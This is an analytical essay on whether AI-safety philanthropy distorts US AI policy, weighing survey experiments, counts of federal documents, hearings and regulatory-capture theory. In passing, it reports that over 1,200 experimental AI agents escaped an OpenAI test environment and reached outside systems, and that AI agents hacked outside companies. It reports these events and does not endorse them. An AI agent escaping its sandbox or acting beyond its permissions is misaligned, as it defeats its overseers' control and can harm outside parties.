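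Risto Uuk, who co-wrote the paper, works at the Future of Life Institute, which in 2023 called for a six-month pause in AI development, so the paper doesn't come from a neutral party. Its examples are accurate, but they show only that present harms still received attention, not how much more they would have received without competition from catastrophic risk.

### The survey experiments

The most rigorous test of this charge so far measured public opinion. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, PNAS, 2025) reports three preregistered online experiments with 10,800 people, run between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

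Each participant in the main treatment groups read five news headlines with short introductions. One group's headlines were all about AI catastrophe, another's about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, and a third's about AI's benefits. A control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in writing would not affect the results. Depending on the study, participants then rated whether AI was capable of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, or how much they would matter.

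The table gives the effect of reading the catastrophe headlines, in points on the rating scale. An asterisk marks results that remained statistically significant after a correction for the large number of tests.

| What participants rated | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28* | not measured | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18* | not measured | +0.12 |
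| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | not measured | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | not measured | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The catastrophe headlines made people somewhat more worried about catastrophe. If they had distracted people from immediate harms, the numbers in the other three rows should be negative, but only one is. That result, a fall of 0.42 in how much people thought immediate harms would matter, just missed significance after the correction (p = 0.051) and disappeared in the larger third study. In every group of that study, participants thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and that the immediate harms were more likely.

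This is good evidence against the idea that frightening headlines make ordinary people forget about bias, though reading five headlines once is limited exposure compared with years of news coverage. More importantly, legislative priorities can differ from public opinion. A participant could rate every danger highly, but a committee has limited time, and work on bioweapons can leave none for hiring algorithms. Voters could go on worrying about bias while their senators' staff drafted bills about something else. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of how people talk about AI, similarly argues that the experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals but leave open what happens to institutional agendas, funding and expertise.

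### Counting documents, hearings and laws

*Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to measuring the agenda itself. It examines 684 federal AI documents, including bills, laws, executive orders and agency guidance, whose last major activity was between January 2020 and January 20, 2026. For each kind of risk, the paper counts the documents that raise it and those that also set out specific measures in some detail.

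| Type of harm | Documents that raise it | With detailed measures |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of privacy | 184 | 48 |
| Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation | 160 | 62 |
| Disinformation, surveillance and influence at scale | 130 | 50 |
| Dangerous capabilities in AI systems | 123 | 40 |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 112 | 48 |
| Discrimination | 87 | 37 |
| AI pursuing its own goals | 38 | 10 |
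| Inequality and worse jobs | 36 | 7 |
| Centralisation of power | 21 | 1 |

These figures give the charge mixed support. Privacy and fraud top the table, and the scenario critics ridicule most, AI pursuing its own goals, appears in under 6% of the documents. But discrimination, the central concern of AI ethics for a decade, comes up less often in federal documents than weapons or dangerous capabilities. Only one document discusses concentrated power, the experts' second-ranked worry, in detail.

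The count can't show displacement because it pools six years, which hides any relative decline in attention to discrimination as Open Philanthropy's money arrived. It also gives a bill that died in committee the same weight as an executive order, omits general civil rights and privacy laws that apply to AI but don't mention it, and relies on an AI model to classify the documents. The archive comes from CSET, whose largest donor is Open Philanthropy, but the archive is meant to cover most federal AI laws and proposals, which leaves little room for a donor's preferences to shape it.

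State governments offer a rough comparison, since Horizon's placement tracks don't include them. Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating AI*, read the reports of all 18 state AI committees that had published one. Of these reports, 61% discussed discrimination and toxic content, 13% discussed cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm, and none discussed AI pursuing its own goals. In federal documents, by contrast, weapons come up far more often than discrimination.

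National security comes up in 415 of the 684 federal documents. One would expect that focus if safety philanthropy had tilted the federal agenda, but also if it had had no effect, because the federal government, unlike the states, runs the military and intelligence agencies. Separating the two explanations would require comparing congressional offices that had a fellow with similar offices that didn't, or the same offices before and after a fellow arrived.

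The evidence on hearings is thinner. Leach studied the six "Oversight of AI" hearings that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, with 21 witnesses and 15 hours of testimony. Two were about present harms, one on journalism and one on election deepfakes, and the others had broader titles such as "Principles for Regulation". Safety-minded staff might have had influence on this subcommittee, since its chairman, Richard Blumenthal, had a Horizon fellow in his office. Yet the subcommittee returned to AI repeatedly and gave two full hearings to present harms, which fits poorly with the idea that Congress gets only one chance.

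Leach also offers a rival explanation for the neglect of present harms. The witnesses came overwhelmingly from the technology industry, and she argues that their stories about progress made stricter regulation look infeasible or even anti-American. The state reports fit this explanation. Migineishvili and colleagues found that the reports discuss AI's benefits in much more depth than its risks, and mention no risks in agriculture. The promise of AI, which didn't originate with safety philanthropy, may crowd out discussion of every kind of harm.

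Lawmakers kept passing laws about present harms. States had enacted one AI-related law by 2016 and more than 131 by 2024. In 2025 Congress passed the Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones. Migineishvili and colleagues describe national AI policy as otherwise largely stalled. Since Congress has passed so little on either catastrophic risk or present harms, it is hard to argue that the first has displaced the second.

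News coverage and research don't show catastrophic risk crowding out present harms either. Existential risks made up about 3.5% of the AI risks that *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) classified in the news, compared with 31% for societal risks. In *Brainrot*, Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) searched papers from leading AI conferences and found that discrimination and false information were still the main safety topics in 2025. They found that chatbot addiction and the loss of human skills were neglected, accounting for only 10 of roughly 18,000 papers even when combined with other threats to mental health. Neither ethics researchers nor those focused on catastrophic risk have paid these harms much attention.

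The strong form of the displacement claim, that concern about catastrophe has pushed present harms off the agenda, therefore looks wrong. But the counts can't rule out the weaker claim that discrimination in particular would have received more federal attention if donors had paid for different experts, and this could easily be true.

### Whether the two agendas can share tools

Attention to catastrophic risk crowds out present harms less if the same rules address both. An independent audit can check whether a model is racially biased and whether it helps with weapons, and a duty to report serious incidents can cover both wrongful arrests and cyberattacks. Many federal documents discuss problems common to both agendas. Hung and colleagues found 261 that mention unreliable systems and 163 that mention a lack of transparency.

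*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that the social and political damage from existing AI can worsen other existential risks. If so, someone who cares only about human survival has a reason to work on some present harms. The argument is stronger for disinformation, which could hinder a government's response to a crisis, than for an unfair loan decision, which is wrong even if it has no effect on humanity's survival.

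Critics have a good answer to the point about shared tools, which is that someone has to decide what to test for. Britain built one of the most capable public AI testing bodies in the world, then announced that the body would not focus on bias. Its expertise could in principle serve both agendas, but that does little to help someone whom a biased system has turned down for a job.

### Safety as an argument against regulation

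Some critics think that AI safety work can weaken regulation even when it is sincere and technically sound. *Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) describes how this happens with safety evaluations. Companies promise to adopt stronger safeguards if tests show that a model has reached a dangerous level of capability. The companies present the tests as rigorous enough to make these voluntary promises credible, but they also call the science of testing immature, which becomes an argument for waiting to regulate. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote about SB 1047 that this immaturity "is a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". In this account, governments and universities then work on improving the tests, which makes the voluntary system look more respectable.

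Yew and Judge accept that government needs technical experts to check what companies tell it, and they don't claim that evaluations protect no one. Both have posts at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, which does safety research. They write about companies rather than placed staff. The paper's one link to safety philanthropy is that it cites Holden Karnofsky, a former chief executive of Open Philanthropy, for its account of these conditional promises.

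SB 1047 is mixed evidence for this charge. Amodei used the immaturity of the science to argue for a less prescriptive bill, as Yew and Judge would predict. But the bill would have imposed binding rules aimed at catastrophic risk, and large parts of the industry opposed it. If talk of catastrophe were simply a way to avoid regulation, the companies should have been happier with the bill.

Talk of present harms can also be convenient for companies. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said that AI's current problems deserved full attention and was sceptical of predictions about its future powers, according to Swoboda and colleagues. Meta also belonged to an industry alliance that wanted exceptions for open-source models in SB 1047. Companies will use whichever argument helps them avoid the rule they most dislike, so Meta's position doesn't make the ethics researchers wrong,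 any more than Amodei's letter makes safety researchers wrong.

By 2026 some critics on the left had moved from criticizing the agenda to criticizing the donors' motives. In *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism*, published in The New Republic, Gyauch-Lewis (2026) argued that Silicon Valley's elite embraced effective altruism because it justified their wealth and power. This claim about motives is hard to test. Even if it is true, the warnings about AI could still be correct, since people sometimes hold true beliefs for self-serving reasons. The movement was also not serving everyone in power by then. The article begins with effective altruists in open conflict with the Trump White House, after the Defense Department had posted the slogan "Americanism, not Effective Altruism".

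## The charge from opponents of AI regulation: a donor network manufactures alarm

Opponents of AI regulation distrust Dustin Moskovitz's money as much as the ethics researchers do, but they want less regulation, while the ethics researchers want different regulation. The opponents say a few donors have paid for so many warnings about AI that politicians and the public now mistake one movement's view for common sense.

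### From one company to a whole movement

The campaign began on October 14, 2025, when David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's AI and crypto czar, wrote that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He also blamed the company for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was hurting startups (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Presumably he meant that Anthropic frightens lawmakers into passing rules that it can afford to follow and smaller rivals can't. Jack Clark, the Anthropic co-founder whose post had provoked Sacks, called the attack "perplexing" and said the company agreed with the administration in many areas (The Decoder, *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*). Dario Amodei also rebutted the attack and stressed his agreement with Vice President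 JD Vance (Nolan, 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*).

By November Sacks had begun blaming Americans' distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of effective altruist billionaires, according to Roytburg (2025), in *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike*. He relied on Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who maps the organisations that warn about AI. In Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic*, she attributes the spread of hundreds of these organisations to three donors: Moskovitz, the early Skype employee Jaan Tallinn, and Sam Bankman-Fried, the convicted founder of the crypto exchange FTX.

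In September 2026 senior officials joined the criticism of effective altruism. *What you need to know about the AI guardrails debate* (Hallas, 2026) reports that several AI executives had just called for slower development after AI agents hacked outside companies, and that President Trump largely dismissed the worry as fearmongering. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) quotes the Defense Department's slogan about Americanism and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth on the movement's "sanctimonious rhetoric". It also quotes his under secretary Emil Michael, who called the movement's ideology "dangerous" and "pretty dystopian". The administration ran a pro-AI meme campaign with effective altruists as the enemy (Gold, 2026, *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign*).

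A memo by a Trump political adviser circulated in the White House the following week. It said that effective altruism had "built the AI-doom pipeline" and put "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families". *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) reports that the memo names Amodei as one of the people who built the movement's network, though he says he isn't a member.

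Conservative news outlets reported on the funding behind AI regulation advocacy. On September 15, Fox News linked Moskovitz's network to the push for regulation in Mizell's *Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz's 'effective altruism' network tied to AI regulation push* (2026), but attributed the word "coordinated" to critics. Two days later, the Washington Examiner ran Crozier's *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* (2026), which makes the full accusation in its title.

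### The echo argument

The evidence these critics have collected supports a better argument than the one they usually make. It goes something like this:

1. A few donors pay for much of the research, journalism, advocacy and government staff concerned with catastrophic AI risk.
2. People who seem to have reached the same view independently therefore often depend on the same money.
3. Officials hear the view from all sides and take it for a consensus.
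4. They then adopt rules that slow down American AI.

Donors can create a false impression of consensus without anyone coordinating. Suppose 20 out of 100 experts expect a catastrophe, and a donor pays for ten of the 20 to work in Washington while nobody pays for the other 80. The ten may all be sincere and may never have met, but a senator who consults them will hear unanimous alarm even though most experts disagree.

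The standard reply, which Roytburg makes, is that the hundreds of groups on Weiss-Blatt's map use similar language but don't necessarily coordinate. This is a good answer to Sacks's allegation of a propaganda campaign, because sharing a donor is very weak evidence of a plot. But it doesn't answer the echo argument, which requires only that the donor choose whom to fund.

### How much money there is

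The first step is mostly true, since one funder pays for people in all four fields, and the donors themselves disclose much of the evidence. Open Philanthropy's grants to Horizon, CSET, RAND and the Center for AI Safety are public. It is also the largest donor to the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which pays reporters' salaries at outlets such as Bloomberg, TIME and NBC News, according to the Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue*.

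The totals are less reliable. Weiss-Blatt put the figure at $1.6 billion in Techdirt's *2024*, while Roytburg puts it at more than $1 billion. *The $43 Billion Machine*, from the Bull Moose Project, a conservative advocacy group, adds $37.8 billion in pledges to $5.9 billion already given. The $5.9 billion includes all $3.9 billion of Coefficient Giving's grants. But Coefficient Giving is also a major funder of global health and animal welfare, according to Semafor's *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, so the $43 billion includes a lot of spending that has nothing to do with AI. AlgorithmWatch, which studies the social effects of automated systems, puts Open Philanthropy's grants for AI alignment research at $336 million. That leaves out its policy grants, but it is a more useful guide to the scale of the funding than $43 billion.

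The Bull Moose Project also reports that 99.8% of the network's political donations went to Democrats. This may well explain why Republicans distrust the network. The figure is weaker evidence of partisanship at Horizon, which had placed more fellows with Republican offices in Congress than with Democratic ones.

### From shared donors to shared opinions

It is harder to show whether the money produces uniform opinions. The Washington Examiner reviewed the work of Tarbell's 16 fellows for 2025, up from seven the year before, and found that AI safety and regulation were among their most frequent subjects. But its examples include deepfakes, eating disorders, cheating, bigoted models and the energy use of data centres. These are mostly present harms, which the ethics researchers accuse the same donors of crowding out. The review also doesn't compare the fellows with other AI reporters, who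 may write about the same things.

Tarbell says that neither it nor its donors control what fellows write, and that it doesn't select for ideology. When its fellow at NBC covered a dispute between OpenAI and the Future of Life Institute, a Tarbell donor, NBC disclosed the connection. Readers can use a disclosure to discount a story, but they can't learn from it which stories went unwritten because nobody paid a reporter to cover them.

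Horizon's fellows don't all agree with the donor either. A source close to Horizon told the Washington Examiner that the fellows' views on effective altruism and export controls vary widely, and some have published essays against apocalyptic arguments and burdensome regulation. This range of views suggests that the donor isn't trying to build an echo chamber.

*How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* (Wang, 2026) makes the fullest case for deliberate coordination. Its account starts on July 21, 2026, when OpenAI and the AI platform Hugging Face disclosed that more than 1,200 experimental agents had escaped an OpenAI test environment and gained access to outside systems. Two days later Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, each introduced an AI bill. On July 28 employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, an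 open letter asking the government to help slow automated AI development. Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, gave organisational support.

Those events are on the record, but Wang's evidence that they were part of a central plan is much weaker. Guidelight's Page Hedley has had an account on the Effective Altruism Forum since 2015, spoke at one of the movement's conferences in 2016, and advises a forecasting institute that gets most of its money from Coefficient Giving. His colleague Steven Adler gave to a political committee funded mainly by Anthropic through another group. These facts suggest that the two men move in the same circles as the donors, but they don't show that any donor asked for the letter or the bills. A simpler explanation for the timing is that a large number of AI agents had just broken out of a test. Lieu cited the incident as his reason, and Obernolte's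 bill was an amended version of an existing one.

In *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, Goertzel (2026) makes a similar inference about one person. Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, left Anthropic in September 2026 because he feared that the AI companies' work would kill everyone, and more than 100 million people read his post within a day. Goertzel, himself an AI developer, argues that Coxon already belonged to the movement before he joined Anthropic and that his departure was part of an orchestrated media strategy. But Goertzel also thinks Coxon's fear "seems heartfelt". Friends who help a frightened man publicise his resignation are doing what any campaign would do, which is very different from manufacturing his fear.

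### Do officials mistake repetition for agreement?

The best evidence for the third step comes from an anonymous AI and biosecurity researcher in *DC vs. Silicon Valley*, who said that policymakers were drifting towards a focus on existential risk because of "that messaging constantly in your face". According to the researcher, Washington had skipped the question of whether there was a risk at all. This is only one person's impression, but the researcher asked for anonymity to avoid losing funding. That is troubling, because a field in which people fear for their grants will appear more unanimous than it is.

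But agreement about the danger now extends well beyond the people Moskovitz pays. Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk, who run or own competitors of Anthropic, have all called for slowing down. The July letter had more than 1,100 signatories from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and other companies, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). Not all the signatories are independent of effective altruism, since many of its adherents have gone to work at AI companies. Still, their salaries come from businesses that would lose money if development slowed, so Coefficient Giving's grants can't explain why they share its worry.

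The Trump administration's response also fits the argument poorly. Its officials had heard the warnings for years and openly despised the people who made them. Yet soon after the alarm over Claude Mythos, the administration was arranging for CAISI to review new models. A new capability seems to have persuaded officials after repeated warnings had failed to.

### What the polls show

Sacks's main evidence that donors had changed public opinion was a survey in which 83% of Chinese respondents thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, compared with 39% of Americans. He attributed the gap to "propaganda money". But China differs from the United States in many other ways, especially in how much the government controls what people read. A better test would compare Americans with people in a similar democracy where the donors had spent little.

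Americans are still worried about AI, even after officials began attacking effective altruism. Forlini cites a Politico poll in which 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, and says anti-AI sentiment seems to have grown during the campaign. Congressional fellows can't have produced this worry, since most voters have never heard of them.

Journalism and advocacy, by contrast, do reach the public. A handful of headlines made people somewhat more worried in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, so years of funded campaigning probably had some effect. But by September 2026 Americans had also heard about runaway agents and heard the heads of AI companies ask for a slowdown. A single poll can't separate the effect of the campaigning from the effect of this news, which seems more than enough to worry people on its own.

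### Would the result slow American AI?

Some of these people openly want to slow AI down. Whether that would harm the country depends mostly on how dangerous the technology is, and the echo argument is not evidence that the danger is small, because a warning can be true even if one billionaire has paid everyone who repeats it. Sacks and his allies therefore still have to argue about the risk itself, but talk of donors tends to replace that debate.

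The policies that the Washington Examiner connects with Horizon fellows are also weak examples of holding America back. One fellow supported export controls at the House Foreign Affairs Committee, and another researched them at the Commerce Department. Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, hosted a fellow before he introduced the GAIN AI Act, which would give American customers priority over foreign ones in buying the best chips. Banks's office didn't respond when asked if the fellow had helped shape it. Such rules cost American chipmakers sales, but they are meant to hold back Chinese AI developers, which is hard to reconcile with the Bull Moose Project's complaint that the network opposes the administration's "China competition agenda."

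The claim about competition between American companies is more plausible. Doescher (2026), in *Why Dario Amodei needs AI regulation for Anthropic to stay on top*, argues that Anthropic needs to keep its place in an effective oligopoly unless its revenue keeps growing extremely fast. Regulation could protect that place if it imposed the same fixed costs on small companies as on large ones. A law that covered only the largest developers would protect Anthropic much less, because Anthropic would have to obey it. Moskovitz, an early investor, would gain from Anthropic's success, but he has publicly worried that the company is advancing too quickly, according to Jacobine (2026) in *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy*.

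### The accusers' own interests

Several of the accusers have money at stake too. Sacks came from venture capital, and by April 2026 he had left office and started an AI super PAC, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). A Democratic donor who told Curi and Caputo that effective altruists' beliefs were "crazy" had invested in an AI company. *The All-In-ification of Trump's AI agenda* (Basu, 2026) attributes the administration's position to a marriage of convenience between Silicon Valley and Trump's movement.

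Opponents of regulation also pay for messages. Build American AI, the sister nonprofit of an industry super PAC, hired an agency to have influencers present Chinese AI as a threat to Americans, according to the newsletter Obsolete. *Right-wing pundits suddenly hate an AI bill* (Johnston, 2026) reports suspiciously similar posts by more than a dozen conservative influencers against a bill to keep advanced chips out of China. Near-identical wording is better evidence of coordination than a common donor is, but it doesn't establish whether anyone paid for the posts, or who.

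None of this refutes the echo argument, which would be just as strong if a disinterested person made it. But anyone who accepts that argument should also discount agreement among people and groups the AI industry funds.

### How the two groups of critics differ

| | AI ethics researchers | Opponents of AI regulation |
|---|---|---|
| What is distorted | Lawmakers' priorities, which favour speculative catastrophes over present harms | Public and official opinion, which exaggerates the danger of AI |
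| Who gains | Large AI companies in general | Anthropic, Democrats and China |
| Remedy | Binding rules on present harms, and a say for the people affected | A federal law that overrides state AI rules, and scrutiny of donors and fellowships |

Both groups think talk of catastrophe is good for business. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, compares it to the tobacco industry's past calls for more research, except that AI companies distract regulators with future dangers instead of casting doubt on present ones. Sacks thinks the fear leads to too much regulation, while Kayser-Bril thinks it helps companies escape regulation. The same warning could do both in different places. It could lead a state to regulate advanced models, for example, while Congress neglects hiring algorithms. But it can't have made regulation as a whole both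 too strict and too weak.

The two groups could probably agree on fuller disclosure of who pays for placed staff, but they could not agree on overriding state law. States have passed most American AI rules, and a broad federal override could remove protections against present harms along with the rules on advanced models that Sacks dislikes.

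## What separates capture from the ordinary use of expertise

David Sacks accused Anthropic of capture because it supported regulation, while many critics of the industry use the same word for companies that escape regulation. Both uses have a basis in academic work, but people who make the charge rarely say what evidence would show it to be false, so "capture" usually means little more than influence by someone they dislike.

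### From Stigler to a stricter test

The best-known theory of capture comes from the economist George Stigler, who concluded in 1971 that regulation is generally "acquired by the industry and designed and operated primarily for its benefit" (quoted in Dickinson's *Law Proofing the Future*, 2026). For example, a licensing rule that keeps newcomers out of a trade may be worth a lot to the firms already there while costing each customer a few dollars, so the firms lobby for it and the customers don't bother to object. Capture can therefore happen without bribery. Engstrom (2013) explains that capture in this account is a structural problem, because some interests organise more easily than others and so keep winning.

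Stigler thought researchers could work out a law's purpose by seeing who gained and who lost from it. Carpenter and Moss (2014) reject this method in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*. They quote the economist Roger Noll, who pointed out that every regulation redistributes income, so anyone who looks for winners will find some. A law on advanced AI would almost certainly help some companies more than others, whatever its sponsors wanted.

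Carpenter and Moss define capture as a process that repeatedly directs regulation away from the public interest and towards the regulated industry's interests, through the industry's own intent and action. Anyone who alleges it should provide:

1. A model of the public interest that argument or evidence could prove wrong.
2. Proof that policy shifted away from that interest and towards the special interest.
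3. Proof that the special interest acted to bring about the shift, meant to do so, and plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

Few accusations of capture pass this test. Carpenter and Moss think American airline regulation before the 1980s comes closest, but even there they find causation hard to prove. They accept that their standard will miss some real capture, but think false diagnoses are currently the more common mistake.

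Carpenter and Moss also distinguish degrees of capture. Under weak capture, a rule does less good than it should but is still better than no rule. Under strong capture, the public would be better off if the government scrapped the rule or replaced it entirely. An industry can capture policy by obtaining rules or by weakening them, and Carpenter and Moss call the second corrosive capture. So Sacks and the industry's critics are both describing possible forms of capture, though neither has shown that it happened.

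### Influence without bribery

Before the financial crisis of 2007–2009, American regulators often sided with the banks, and many of them seem to have sincerely believed that this was good for the country. The law professor James Kwak offers an explanation that doesn't require corruption in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (2014). He argues that regulators are more likely to adopt a position if it comes from people they see as part of their own group (identity), people they look up to (status) or people they know (relationships).

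Kwak's evidence comes largely from experiments. People give more money to members of their own group even when the experimenter formed the groups arbitrarily. In another experiment, researchers labelled some players "stars" after a trivia quiz, and those players received better offers in a bargaining game even though the label was effectively random. Kwak also quotes a blogger whose only material benefit from a meeting at the Treasury was cookies, but who left with more sympathy for the officials there and decided that he had been "corrupted, a little".

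A placed fellow could have all three kinds of influence. The fellow is a colleague, may know more about AI than anyone else in the office, and is there every day. But the same is true of a good permanent employee, so these mechanisms alone aren't enough to distinguish capture from expertise. Kwak admits that it will usually be impossible to prove that cultural capture determined an outcome. In a blog post, *Tobin Project Book on Regulatory Capture* (2013), he wrote that it was hard to tell apart from "plain old ideology". Carpenter and Moss therefore ask for the same proof of cultural capture as of other kinds, including proof that an interest group deliberately set out to shape officials' views. Open Philanthropy's 2021 request, since dropped, for fellows who shared its priorities is some evidence of such an aim.

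Wendy Wagner, another law professor, has described information capture. As Kwak summarises her argument, agencies must consider every submission they receive, so interest groups can get their way by swamping officials with complex material they can't keep up with.

Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, looked for signs of information capture in 2,664 public comments on 40 federal AI proposals and requests for information. Among comments of equal length, those from businesses cited less evidence overall, while those from universities, governments and civil society cited more research and legal sources. Tran and colleagues found little support for the idea that public comments alone lead to information capture. However, citation counts don't measure how hard a comment is to check, and companies can also reach officials in private.

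A fellow could help an office cope with the flood of information that Wagner describes, but an office that can't check a company's claims probably can't check the fellow's either.

Influence and useful information can also come from the same spending. *Regulatory capture and quality* models an industry that can pay for activities that only pull an official towards its view, or for activities that also produce information that improves policy. The hope of influence gives the industry a reason to produce more information, so making officials immune to influence isn't always best for the public. The same could apply to philanthropy. A donor might pay for AI experts only because it hopes to change policy, and the office that received them might still make better decisions.

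### What AI policy experts worry about

AI policy may be unusually prone to capture. Dickinson cites a 2025 paper by Metcalf on AI safety and capture, which lists fast innovation, companies' superior information and the concentration of resources as reasons. Fast innovation also gives donors more influence, because a busy office will rely on whoever can explain the latest model.

*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024) is the most detailed study of how capture might happen. Wei, Ezell and colleagues conducted 17 interviews with AI policy experts in government, universities, think tanks and advocacy groups. They define capture as a policy outcome that is against the public interest and results from industry influence through particular mechanisms. Their definition doesn't require intent, unlike Carpenter and Moss's.

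The table lists the channels that interviewees mentioned most. Wei and colleagues studied only companies, so the last column adds the closest equivalents in safety philanthropy.

| Channel | Interviews | How companies use it | Equivalent in safety philanthropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Steering debate towards some harms, or towards a race with China | Open letters about extinction |
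| Advocacy | 13 | Lobbying, private meetings and dinners | A RAND scientist's licensing plan, shared with congressional staffers |
| Academic capture | 10 | Funding laboratories and supplying computing power | Grants to CSET and other research centres |
| Information management | 9 | Withholding facts about models and training data | Little, since donors don't build the models |
| Status | 7 | Relying on the prestige of engineers and chief executives | Relying on the prestige of technical fellows |
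| Media capture | 7 | Sponsoring content and hosting events with news outlets | Tarbell's fellowships for reporters |

Donors and companies use many of the same channels, so finding that someone has used one of them doesn't show whether capture occurred. Wei and colleagues make the same point about companies, whose participation they call inevitable and often desirable. Most of their interviewees didn't think US policy on general-purpose AI had been captured yet. Most feared that industry influence would lead to weak rules or none, and only three discussed the kind of capture Sacks alleges, in which companies use regulation to hold back competitors.

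The interviewees also named 14 different goals for AI regulation. Preventing harm came up in 15 interviews, and no other goal came up in more than seven. But "harm" could mean a biased loan decision or the end of civilisation, so the interviewees who named it may not have shared a goal.

One interviewee said that companies can pay for government posts that lack public funding. Another, a former congressional staffer, thought that extra technical expertise sometimes made offices less likely to choose the most extreme forms of regulation. This is only one person's impression, but if it is generally true, placing experts in Congress is a poor way to get extreme rules.

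This research has focused more on companies than on donors. Wei was a fellow at RAND, which has taken money from Open Philanthropy, and gifts to RAND paid for the study. This doesn't make its findings about companies wrong. Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, also define capture as something corporations do. They found 249 cases that fit their patterns of capture in 100 articles about the EU's AI Act and three international AI summits. Narratives such as "regulation stifles innovation" were among the most common. But people can sincerely believe this, and about some rules they are surely right. Finding the argument in an article doesn't show that it changed a policy, let alone for the worse. Counting every donor-funded warning about extinction as capture would be the same mistake.

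### Whether a donor with no profit motive can capture policy

Moskovitz's investment in Anthropic complicates his case, but many donors to AI safety have no such stake. Carpenter and Moss wrote their definition with industry in mind, yet they say activists can capture regulation too, for example if they value safety or the environment more than the public does. They also quote James Madison, who defined a faction as a group united by a common impulse "of passion, or of interest", so his concern was not limited to greed.

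Opponents of regulation have taken up this idea. *Dear RegBlog*, from the free-market Competitive Enterprise Institute, argues that environmental organisations captured environmental policy under President Obama. The R Street Institute, another think tank sceptical of regulation, casts AI safety advocates as the "Baptists" in the theory of bootleggers and Baptists. The name comes from bans on Sunday alcohol sales, which Baptists supported on moral grounds and bootleggers supported because they could sell more illegal drink. On this theory, sincere campaigners can help someone else capture a rule without profiting themselves.

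The argument for treating a donor's influence as capture is that a narrow ideology can replace the public's judgment as thoroughly as greed can. Ideology may even be harder to resist. A senator knows to discount a company lobbyist's claims, but might not discount advice from a donor-funded fellow who clearly isn't motivated by money. A company also stops lobbying when the cost exceeds what the rule is worth to it, while a donor who thinks humanity's survival is at stake has little reason to stop. Without anyone profiting, an office could then spend years on a problem that its voters would rank tenth.

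The objection is that "capture" would then cover any successful advocacy. Abolitionists, environmentalists and trade unions all cared about something more than most of the public did, paid people to argue for it, and sometimes won. Stigler's theory also suggests a defence of donors who fund AI safety advocates. Protection from an AI disaster would benefit everyone, while its costs would fall mostly on a few companies, so one would expect the companies to organise and the public not to. The donors are paying for the lobby that the public lacks. This defence works only if the rules the advocates propose do protect the public.

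Whether a donor has captured policy depends largely on what the donor must intend. Carpenter and Moss write that an industry must "actively and knowingly" push regulation away from the public interest. Read literally, this means a sincere donor can never capture anything, because sincere donors think their policies serve the public. It also excuses the probably many chief executives who honestly believe that whatever helps the company helps the country. It makes more sense to require that the group intended the policy, whether or not it recognised the harm. A philanthropist can then be guilty of capture, but this test also covers anyone who openly persuades a legislature to adopt a bad law.

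Separating capture from persuasion also requires asking how the influence worked. Kwak does not object to groups that use argument and evidence, but he worries about influence that sways officials regardless of the merits. A donor's influence therefore looks most like capture when officials never had a real chance to consider the alternatives.

### An invented example

Suppose a nonprofit pays for a fellow in a senator's office, and the nonprofit's main donor worries mostly about catastrophic risk. The fellow drafts a rule, which the senator adopts, requiring developers of the largest AI models to report serious incidents to the government within three days. The rule covers cyberattacks, help with weapons and loss of control, but not wrongful arrests or biased loan decisions.

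| Part of the test | Facts that point to capture | Facts that point to expertise |
|---|---|---|
| Public interest | The reports cost a lot and prevent little, or the omitted harms matter more | The reports help the government stop dangerous failures at a modest cost |
| Policy shift | The office's earlier draft covered every serious harm, and the fellow narrowed it | The senator had already decided to start with catastrophic failures |
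| Action, intent and cause | The donor asked for the narrow version, and the senator saw no other | The donor had no contact with the fellow about the rule, and senior aides compared several versions |

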